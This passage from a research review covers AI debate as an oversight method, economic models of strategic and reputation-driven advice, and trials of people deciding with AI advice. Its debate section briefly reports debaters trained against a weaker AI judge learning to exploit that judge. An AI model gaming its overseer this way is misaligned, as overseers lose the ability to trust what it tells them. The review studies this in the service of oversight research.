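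The single advisor's result is an average of two cases. Judges were right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Hearing both sides was therefore much better than hearing one misleading advisor, but worse than hearing one that was right. On these figures, a single advisor would have to argue for the truth about 70% of the time to do as well as the pair. Whether a principal should prefer a debate depends on how often he thinks his advisor would mislead him if it spoke alone.

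Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turns out to be true, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If we treat the judges' confidence ratings as probabilities, judges with two advisors scored 0.231. Judges with one advisor scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had rated every answer 50%.

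Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, without giving them any hidden text. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after advice from a single advisor. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because judges would have gained almost nine points by tossing a coin. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

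Debate was less dependable when the judge was a weaker AI model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not help significantly. In panels of similar judges, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, but the pattern reversed in diverse panels.

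A wider gap in ability also makes oversight harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which success in all four fell as the system grew stronger, though debate had the highest success rate at a given gap between overseer and system. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge made them more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

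### A second opinion the advisor can predict

Unlike a debater, who knows that the judge will hear the other side, a professional often doesn't know whether her client has also asked a chatbot. She can, however, ask the same chatbot to see what it would have told him. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model this situation in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* and find that even an advisor who wants only accuracy will shift her recommendation away from the truth to offset the chatbot's error.

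Suppose a client wants to know what an antique is worth. The advisor knows it is worth $100, the client's own guess is also $100, and a chatbot's answer would be $80. The client averages his guess with the answers he gets, giving the advisor's answer the same weight as his guess and the chatbot's twice as much. Half of such clients ask the chatbot. If the advisor says $100, those clients settle on (100 + 100 + 2 × 80)/4 = $90.

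In the model, when the client's own guess matches the advisor's target, her best report is

target + Δ × (target − chatbot's answer), where Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

Here p is the chance that the client asks the chatbot, a is the advisor's weight relative to the client's own guess, and t is the chatbot's weight relative to the other two combined. In the example, p is ½ and a and t are both 1, so Δ is 0.4 and the advisor says $108. Clients who asked the chatbot settle on $92 and the others on $104. The average squared error falls from 50 to 40, but clients who did not ask the chatbot now get a worse answer. If the advisor knew that every client would ask the chatbot, she would say $140, and they would all settle on $100.

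The same formula shows what happens when the chatbot is right and the advisor is biased. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers $100 and the advisor wants clients to settle on $120. With no chatbot, she says $140, adding $20 to offset the client's own guess, and the client settles on $120. When half of her clients ask the chatbot, she says $148. Those who ask settle on $112. The others settle on $124, further from the right answer than if nobody had asked. If every client asks, she says $180 and they all settle on $120. The chatbot therefore restrains her only when she doesn't know which clients use it.

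The model assumes that clients never adjust for her strategy, but a client who understood her strategy could work backwards from $108 to $100. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game with 69 people on a university course. Participants gave weights of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to a workplace AI and 0.28 to a personal AI. The average error in final forecasts was 24.9 when the workplace AI's recommendation offset the personal AI's error and 30.3 when the advice was unadjusted, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance.

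The game also suggests that advisors will have trouble predicting who gets a second opinion. People had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice, and the share who obtained it fell from 51% with a four-character code to 25% with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 people never obtained it in the ten rounds that required a code.

### Advisors who want to be believed next time

An advisor who expects repeat business risks losing it by lying. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a principal who doesn't know the advisor's motives and judges her by her record. She becomes credible by providing accurate and valuable information, and her credibility can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. At some point, however, she may gain more by using that credibility to deceive the principal.

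Suppose a broker earns $1,000 each time a client follows her advice and expects nine more consultations. If a lie would end the relationship, she profits from it only if it earns her more than $9,000. The prospect of losing future fees deters lies that would earn her little, but not one that would earn her $20,000, and it deters less as the relationship nears its end. A long record of honest advice on small matters is therefore weak evidence about how she will behave when much more is at stake. This deterrent also works only if the client eventually learns the truth.

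A concern for reputation can make even an honest advisor lie. In Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, the advisor wants exactly what the principal wants, but the principal suspects that the advisor may be biased towards one decision. One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

Suppose an investor thinks his advisor is equally likely to be honest or to be someone who always recommends a fund she wants to sell. An honest advisor can tell a good fund from a bad one 90% of the time, and half of all funds are good. If she reports honestly and says the fund is bad, the investor knows that she is not a seller. If she says it is good and it does well, the probability that she is honest is

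(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

Her reputation has fallen from 50% to 47% even though she was right. If the fund does badly, her reputation falls to 9%. She therefore has a reason to call some good funds bad. She may do this so that the investor will follow her good advice in future, rather than out of vanity. Morris shows that if she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

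Morris identifies three effects of letting the principal judge the advisor by her record: biased advisors restrain themselves, the principal learns something about the kind of advisor he has, and honest advisors hold back. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, so a principal might sometimes do better if he could commit to ignoring what an advisor said last time.

Advisors who want to look well informed cause a different problem. Morris credits Scharfstein and Stein with observing that managers who want to seem smart will sometimes say what people expect, an idea that Ottaviani and Sørensen and others explored further. Take the earlier patient, who has a 30% chance of an aggressive tumour, and suppose his doctor reads scans correctly 65% of the time. If she reads his scan as aggressive, the chance rises to 44%, which is above the 37.5% threshold, so he should have surgery. But the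 tumour is still more likely to be slow, so a doctor who mainly wants to be proved right will say "slow". If she says this whatever the scan shows, the patient averages 76, the same as with no advisor, instead of the 78.4 he would get from her honest reading.

Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, study an advisor who wants to seem both skilled and unbiased to a principal who is unsure whether she is either. If she cares enough about both reputations, she may tell the truth even when she is biased. But then the principal learns nothing about her bias, since biased and unbiased advisors behave alike. If his later decisions matter more than the current one, he may be better off when biased advisors sometimes lie now, because lying reveals their bias.

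### Penalties and spot checks

Lying can also burden the advisor directly. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists the effort of falsifying records, people's dislike of lying, and random audits with penalties. He finds that when bigger lies are increasingly burdensome, advisors still almost always exaggerate, but a principal who knows their incentives can correct for it.

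Take the manager who wants 0.1 million more than her project needs, and suppose that overstating the need now costs her k times the square of the overstatement. Over most of the range, she overstates by a steady amount e and the owner subtracts e. Raising her request slightly brings in a slightly larger grant, which is worth 2 × 0.1 to her per unit, and costs her 2ke per unit. These balance when

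e = 0.1/k

If k is 5, she overstates by 0.02, and the owner can subtract that to find the exact need. She can't stop exaggerating, because he would subtract 0.02 from an honest request too. But she can't ask for more than the full million, so she requests that amount for roughly the neediest 3% of projects, and the owner cannot tell them apart. If k is 1, she overstates by 0.1 and requests the maximum for about 14% of projects. As the penalty for lying grows, her reports approach the truth.

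Random checks can create such a cost even if the principal can afford to verify only a few reports. Suppose a lie gains the advisor g, the principal checks a fraction q of reports, a check exposes a lie with probability d, and an exposed liar pays F. Lying stops paying when

q × d × F > g

A surgeon who earns $5,000 from an unnecessary operation might have one case in 20 reviewed, with an 80% chance that the reviewer spots a false diagnosis. Each lie then has a 4% chance of exposure, so the penalty must exceed $125,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. If the law caps the penalty at $50,000, the chance of exposure must exceed 10%, so the hospital would have to review more than one case in eight.

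| Chance that a lie comes to light | Penalty needed to deter a $5,000 lie |
|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 |
| 4% | $125,000 |
| 1% | $500,000 |

The required penalty rises if reviewers sometimes mistake honest reports for lies. Suppose they do so in 10% of the honest cases they check. An honest surgeon then has a 0.5% chance of a penalty in each case, so lying adds only 3.5 percentage points to her risk. The penalty must rise to about $143,000, and honest surgeons pay an average of about $700 per case for lies they did not tell. Some may refuse the work, or avoid recommending surgery in doubtful cases.

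A flat penalty also deters lies only up to a certain gain. The $125,000 penalty that deters a $5,000 lie won't deter a $10,000 one unless the hospital checks more often when more is at stake. The surgeon must not be able to predict which cases the hospital will review, or she could lie in the others. Repeated lying is easier to catch. If each lie has a 4% chance of being exposed, the chance of exposing at least one in 20 is 56%. Whenever the hospital catches a surgeon lying, it can then reopen her earlier cases to look for other lies.

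Even then, a reviewer who checks only whether each statement is true will miss the surgeon who frightens a patient with a true story. To catch her, the reviewer would have to compare what she told the patient with everything in the file.

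## How accurate advice can stop useful checking

An advisor with no reason to lie can still make decisions worse. People often check things for themselves after taking advice, and the advice affects how much checking seems worthwhile. For instance, a doctor who has seen an AI system's risk score may order fewer tests. Her decisions can get worse without contradicting Good's theorem, because the benefit in the theorem includes the effort she saves.

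In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang analyse an AI advisor that has no aims of its own. The principal knows how accurate it is, updates her beliefs correctly and then chooses how much to check. She maximizes net utility, which is gross utility (the expected payoff of her final decision) minus the cost of checking.

The cost of a check depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The main examples measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone who thinks every state equally likely. The cost is a price multiplied by the average amount the check reduces the entropy of the person's beliefs.

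### An AI that finds every severe case

A doctor is deciding whether to treat patients who each have one of three conditions. Treatment is worth 3 to a patient with the severe condition, 1 to a patient with the low-risk condition, and −3 to a patient with the third condition, which treatment makes worse. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The prior probabilities are 10% for the severe condition, 30% for the low-risk condition and 60% for the third.

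If she treated everyone, the average payoff would be 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.2, so without tests she would treat nobody. With perfect knowledge she would average 0.6, but tests that settled every case would reduce that by 0.9. She therefore orders less thorough tests.

Now suppose an AI identifies severe cases perfectly but cannot tell the other two conditions apart. The doctor treats every patient it flags, leaves the rest untreated and orders no tests.

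| Condition | Patients per 1,000 | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Low-risk | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmful to treat | 600 | 9 | 0 |

With the AI, 14 additional severe patients get treatment and 9 patients avoid a harmful one, but 133 low-risk patients miss a treatment that would have helped them. Gross utility falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. But the doctor's net utility rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because she no longer loses 0.244 to testing.

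She has nothing left to learn about a patient the AI flags. A patient it does not flag has a one-third chance of being low-risk and a two-thirds chance of being harmed by treatment. A test that showed which of these patients were low-risk would let her treat them, for an average gain of 0.33, but it would cost 0.64.

Less thorough tests are not worthwhile either. With these costs, a doctor who would otherwise treat nobody gains from testing only if

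Σ P(state) × e^(payoff from treating in that state) > 1

Before the AI's report, the sum is 2.85, of which severe cases contribute 2.01. It falls to 0.94 for a patient the AI has not flagged. Without the AI, the chance of finding severe cases justifies the tests, which also pick up many low-risk cases. Once the AI has found the severe cases, the low-risk ones alone are not worth testing for. Small changes to the payoffs, the probabilities or the price of testing do not change this result.

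### When advice cannot do this

Let G(μ) be the gross utility of a principal who starts with beliefs μ and then does the checking that maximizes her net utility. Advice moves her from the prior μ₀ to one of several posteriors μ₁, μ₂ and so on, with probabilities α₁, α₂ and so on. It therefore changes her gross utility by

Σ αᵢ G(μᵢ) − G(μ₀)

If G is convex, this change is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. Chen, Lin and Huang prove that convexity is also necessary. If G is not convex, then for some prior, an advisor with only two possible reports lowers gross utility. In the treatment example, G is 3 for a flagged patient and 0 for an unflagged one. At the prior, the line joining those points is at 0.300, below G's value of 0.364.

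They also prove that this kind of harm is impossible when there are only two states, whatever the payoffs and the number of possible acts. The example of the patient with an aggressive or slow tumour shows why. Suppose he would have more tests whenever the probability of an aggressive tumour was between 15% and 60%, and would stop when it reached either end of that range. Starting from 30%, he would reach 60% a third of the time and choose surgery, and otherwise reach 15% and choose surveillance. He would average 82 on the earlier scale.

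The family doctor's report moves the probability to 63% or 10%, and the patient has no tests after either answer. Yet he averages 83.8. With two states, advice ends his testing only if it has moved the probability at least as far as the tests would have. With three states, advice can answer one question and leave him with too little reason to investigate another.

The proof assumes a principal who reasons perfectly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, estimated a similar curve for real people who judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's probability estimate. Participants' accuracy was convex in that estimate. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the drop in effort did not outweigh the benefit of seeing the estimate.

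### Sorting cases when some matter more

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) reached a more reassuring result with an earlier model in *Human and Machine*. In their model, a person with limited attention gets accurate but incomplete information from a machine. The machine always improves overall accuracy, though it can increase some kinds of error and make the person work harder.

Suppose 10 of 100 job applicants are suitable, and a recruiter who checks an applicant judges correctly 80% of the time. She does better to reject everyone without checking, which is right for 90 applicants. A machine then correctly rules out 80 unsuitable applicants. Half of the remaining 20 are suitable, so checking them is now worth the effort. She accepts eight suitable applicants and two unsuitable ones. She is now right about 96 applicants, but she has done more work and hired two unsuitable people,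 where before she hired none. Boyacı and colleagues find that machines increase people's effort in this way when attention is scarcest, for instance under time pressure.

Their main model has two states, and a correct answer is worth the same in either. Boyacı and colleagues extend the result on accuracy to a case with three states. Chen, Lin and Huang show that, with entropy costs, advice cannot lower gross utility in any sorting task where all correct answers are equally valuable, however many categories there are. With three categories, this holds even if some correct answers are worth more than others. These results don't apply to the treatment example, which is not a sorting task because the doctor has only two acts for three conditions.

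Advice can do harm when there are four categories. In one example, a triage nurse sends each patient to one of four queues. Three are for serious conditions, each with a probability of about 12.7% and a score of 30 for a correct choice. The fourth is for routine cases, with a probability of 62% and a score of 5. Checking is so demanding that the nurse can do only a little. Without advice, she ignores the routine queue and tries to tell the serious conditions apart. She gets 40% of them right, compared with a third if she guessed.

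An AI then gives the nurse one of two reports. The first, given four times in five, raises the probability that a case is routine to 70%, and the second lowers it to 30%. After the first report, the nurse checks much less and sends about 85% of patients to the routine queue, so a patient with a serious condition reaches the right queue only 7% of the time.

| Per 1,000 patients | Without AI | With AI |
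|---|---|---|
| Serious cases in the right queue (of 380) | 153 | 72 |
| Routine cases in the right queue (of 620) | 0 | 480 |
| Average score per patient | 4.594 | 4.567 |

Chen, Lin and Huang call this attention dilution. The loss in gross utility is less than 1%, and net utility rises from 4.19 to 4.35. But an audit that counted every patient equally would show a large improvement, from 15% of patients in the right queue to 55%. Chen, Lin and Huang recommend that auditors measure accuracy separately for each category and record how much follow-up checking people do.

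### Better advice and advice that is easier to read

Making an advisor more informative can increase the harm before reducing it. Suppose the AI in the treatment example works for only some patients, and the doctor can see when it is working. As its coverage grows from no patients to all of them, gross utility falls linearly from 0.364 to 0.300. If the developers then add a second system that identifies all three conditions, and gradually extend it to all patients, gross utility rises linearly from 0.300 to 0.600. Every step makes the advice more informative in Blackwell's sense, but the second system must cover about 21% of patients before decisions are as good as they were with no AI.

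The same construction produces a path of this kind whenever a harmful report exists. In another of the paper's examples, the principal has a safe option that never does badly, but without advice she investigates and never takes it. One of the AI's two reports leaves her unsure, and she then mostly takes the safe option instead of investigating. The AI supplies about a fifth of the information she would need to be certain of the state, but gross utility falls from 5.36 to 4.42. Complete information would raise utility to 5.72. The model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, also implies that a better AI can worsen joint results, because people have less reason to stay attentive.

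Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. Suppose the principal must spend effort to interpret the AI's report and can choose how closely to read it. If the doctor in the treatment example can interpret the report without effort, she reads it in full because it spares her the tests, and gross utility is 0.300. If interpreting it takes more effort per unit of information than testing, she ignores it and gross utility returns to 0.364.

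Decisions can be worst when advice is moderately hard to interpret. In a separate numerical example, gross utility is 3.71 without advice, 3.47 when the advice takes no effort to interpret, and 3.45 when it takes a moderate amount. In that last case, the principal takes in less of the advice, but still enough to discourage her from checking.

### Who loses

The doctor gains by her own reckoning, but her patients lose on average. They bear the results of her decisions but not the effort of testing, so gross utility is the measure that matters to them. A patient who decided for himself and paid for his own tests would get the saving as well as the worse decision. An employer who pays an employee the same salary however much she checks gets the worse decisions and may get none of the saving.

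The AI lowers the quality of decisions by 0.064 per patient and reduces the burden of testing by 0.244, as the doctor weighs it. That reduction may well be worth more than the loss if she would spend the time she saves on other patients who need it. The AI does harm overall only if the true burden of testing is less than about 26% of the weight she gives it, which could happen if she cares much more about her own effort than about her patients' health.

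The hospital could require the doctor to run the tests she would have run without the AI. The tests and the AI's reports together would raise gross utility to 0.407, higher than with either alone. But the tests would add only 0.107 to gross utility and would still cost 0.141, even though the AI has already removed some of the uncertainty. A patient would want this rule, but someone who counted the doctor's costs in full would reject it.

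Delaying the AI's report until after the tests would also give 0.407, but only if the doctor did not expect the report. If she knows the AI will find every severe case, she has no reason to test for them, and the sum that must exceed 1 is only 0.95.

In other situations, the promise of later advice encourages checking. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) describes an experiment in which people bought more information when they knew that free information would follow, as long as one state was more likely than the other at the start. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* explains that a signal too weak to change a decision by itself may change it when combined with a later one. In Green's payoff table, the report that is right 60% of the time was worth nothing by itself. If a second, independent report of the same quality will follow for free, the first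 is worth 0.04, because two reports of "state 1" raise the probability of that state to 69%, just enough for the principal to switch acts.

Even the principal is not certain to gain from advice. The gain is guaranteed when entropy determines the cost of checking, because advice then lowers the average cost of any given test. Chen, Lin and Huang give another example with the same treatment payoffs but different probabilities, a different AI and a cost based on 1 − Σ p². In this example, the AI lowers gross utility from 1.11 to 0.86 and net utility from 0.63 to 0.50. The tests the doctor would have run without advice cost 0.48, but after the AI's report the same tests would cost an average of 0.66. Net utility could not fall if a laboratory charged a fixed price for each test, because the doctor could ignore the report and order the same tests for the same money.

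An advisor who cares only about the quality of the decision may have a reason to say less. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study such an advisor, who ignores the effort the principal spends taking in information. They prove that full disclosure is always best for her if the decision involves a single issue, as it does with two possible states of the world. With more issues, she may do better to leave out some information so that the principal attends to other information.

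Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management*, gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is true, false or uncertain. If attention takes some effort, but fairly little, she should present some of the true and false answers as uncertain. He then attends more closely to what she does teach and scores better. He is no better off by his own reckoning, and may be worse off, because he counts the effort as well as the score and she has left him less choice about what to learn.

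## What trials of human decisions with AI advice have found

In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they could see an AI's predictions. The advice helped, but people would have done better still by copying the AI every time, since it was right 73% of the time. The same researchers also asked people to classify pictures of birds, with an AI that was again 73% accurate. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's predictions, so the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

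### Two benchmarks, two answers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use these results to illustrate a pattern they found across 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They expressed differences in standard deviations so they could average results from different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

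The result depended largely on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, as with the birds, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. Where the AI was better, as with the hotel reviews, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these set-ups. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

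Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older predictive programs. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) ran a new analysis of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. They had AI agents search for experiments, extract the results and update the averages as new papers appeared. The agents had included 420 papers by 26 October 2026.

| Performance of people with AI, compared with | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, up to October 2026 |
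|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses have almost no experiments in common, so better models do not seem to have changed the pattern. But only 54 of the 451 newer experiments also tested the AI alone, and leaving out the outliers shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so the newest models probably have little effect on the average.

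The first row of the table matters most to someone who would otherwise decide alone, while the second matters more to an organization that could let the AI decide. The second row sets a demanding standard, however, because researchers identify the better of the two after seeing the results, and an organization has to choose beforehand.

The type of task also seems to matter. In the 2024 analysis, people who chose from a fixed set of options with an AI's help scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above it, though this could be chance. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the earlier experiments. In the newer ones, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but the experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways.

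### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An example shows how advice can help someone without making her as accurate as the advisor. Suppose a doctor and an AI each read the same 100 scans:

| Who reads the scan correctly | Scans |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 |
| Only the doctor | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The doctor alone is right 70 times and the AI 80 times. If she always follows the AI, she is right 80 times but makes 10 mistakes she would have avoided by herself. Following wrong advice is over-reliance. If she never follows the AI, she is right 70 times and makes 20 mistakes it would have prevented, which is under-reliance.

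Suppose she cannot tell which of them is right and tosses a coin whenever they disagree. She would get 75 right on average (60 + 10 + 5), which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, she would have to overrule it at more than twice the rate when only she is right as when only the AI is. For example, if she overruled it in eight of the ten cases where only she was right and in four of the 20 where only the AI was, she would be right 84 times.

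In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua looked for over-reliance on AI advice. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. They had to judge the applicants' ability at maths, using data from an international test of adult skills (Collins, *Human-AI collaboration*, 2024). Dell'Acqua randomly chose some of the recruiters to receive an AI's recommendations, and the quality of the AI varied. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort. According to the D3 Institute at Harvard, those with the worse AI were less inclined to pick the candidate it recommended automatically.

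In a passage that Collins quotes, the business professor Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI also made worse decisions than recruiters with the worse AI or none. Neither comparison includes the AI alone. If the better AI was more accurate than the recruiters, someone who always copied it might have made better decisions than all of them.

Other experiments have found mainly under-reliance. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants were more accurate when they saw estimates from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, than when they worked without them. But when the AI was confident, participants were less accurate than the AI alone, so they would have done better by following it. They gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but relied too heavily on their own impressions. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier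 model from mid-2026, even the best arrangement of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

People also under-rely on human advisors. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games and let them revise their answers after seeing those of a stronger or weaker player. Good advice could have narrowed the gap between weak and strong players but did not, partly because the weaker players lost more by sticking to their first answers.

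Reliance can change as people get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half of them, while others accepted almost all.

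The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. Agreement rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because a radiologist can agree with the AI when both are wrong. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate did not change. This is reassuring, but the death rate is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. The comparison is also with the same hospitals before they used the AI, so it does not show how the AI would have performed alone.

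### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor can trust an AI to the right degree and still misuse its advice if she forgets that she and the AI are looking at the same X-ray. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 16 of those 20 and of 16 of the 80 without pneumonia. A doctor who sees the shadow should therefore put the chance of pneumonia at 50%.

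An AI also reports 50%, based on the same shadow. This tells her nothing new, so she should stay at 50%. But suppose she treats the report as a separate finding that, like the shadow, is four times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. Her odds then rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If she gives antibiotics whenever the probability is above 60%, she will now give them to every patient with the shadow, although half don't need them.

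Radiologists made this mistake in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The experiment had 227 radiologists assess 324 chest X-rays from past patients. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the simplest of the experiment's three designs. In that design, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases: 15 with the X-ray alone, 15 with the AI's predictions added, 15 with the patient's clinical history added, and 15 with both.

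Access to patients' histories improved radiologists' assessments. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, only in cases where the AI was highly confident. Yet the AI alone outperformed 78% of the radiologists, according to a summary on the website Empirical Economics of AI.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. These two errors cannot reliably cancel each other. Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia example gives the AI's report half the weight it would deserve as independent evidence, so that it doubles her odds instead of quadrupling them. She ends up at 67%, above the correct 50%. If the AI had instead spotted an equally telling sign that she had missed, the correct answer would be 80%, and her 67% would be too low. To get both cases right, she needs to know what the AI's prediction is based on as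 well as how accurate it is.

### Recommending an answer or asking for attention

An AI can also help without suggesting an answer. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues) describes a 2025 experiment that compared these two kinds of advice. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only told the players that the moment was critical. In the rest, they had no help.

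Players made the best decisions at critical moments when the AI recommended moves, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Prompts to pay attention improved the critical moves by less but also led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of advice gave better results than no AI.

Poulidis and colleagues attribute the slump after recommended moves to reduced effort and broken concentration. One participant, quoted in the version on INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, "got lazy and just trusted" the recommendations without calculating. Another possible cause is that a player who copies a strong move may not understand the position it leads to, while one who finds the move himself usually knows what he means to do next. That problem would not arise in unrelated decisions, such as reading different patients' X-rays, so the result may apply best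 to tasks in which each step depends on the last.

The best form of advice also depends on the person. The prompts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, but weaker players benefited less and often needed the move itself. Knowing that a position is critical helps little if a player cannot find the right move by looking harder. Poulidis and colleagues add that a prompt needs time to work, so a pilot about to hit another aircraft should be told which way to turn.

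Advice can also omit detail by giving an answer without a precise probability. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the same participants saw the AI's exact estimate in one arrangement and one of just three signals, much like a traffic light, in another. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. They judged each statement once, so the experiment did not test whether simpler signals affect later decisions.

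### When the advice stops

People who decide better with an AI may do worse when it is unavailable. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the answer to each problem ready, and others worked alone. After 12 problems the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more unaided. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group that had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

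The size of that gap is misleading. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with the AI, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, used an unaided pretest instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

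In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who had no access to the AI. This suggests that hints do less harm, but the participants chose how to use the AI. The few who had access but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the group without access, so people who turned down help were probably different to begin with.

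People who worked alone had also just practised on 11 similar problems, so the gap may reflect practice that the AI users missed more than any ability they lost. A session of about 15 minutes also cannot show how long the gap lasts.

Poulidis and other researchers ran a longer trial, in which chess club members trained online at home. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) reports 216 participants and 12 weeks of training. Everyone received the same automatic tips and feedback, but one group also had a button that revealed the best move (*Research platform overview*). The group with the button learned less. Since both groups had AI help, the trial shows the effect of answers on demand, not of AI help in general.

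#### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

Experienced professionals need less practice, so a decline in their unaided work would be stronger evidence that AI erodes skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer.

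| | Examinations | Found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Doctors found more with AI than without it in the same months, but no more than they had found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is, because the doctors in the unaided groups had also been using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one would first have to check whether those doctors had used AI.

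The main weakness of the Polish study is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the study has no data on inspection times. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex, though other differences between the patients could have mattered.

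Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if luck had partly raised their rates in the first period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

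| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

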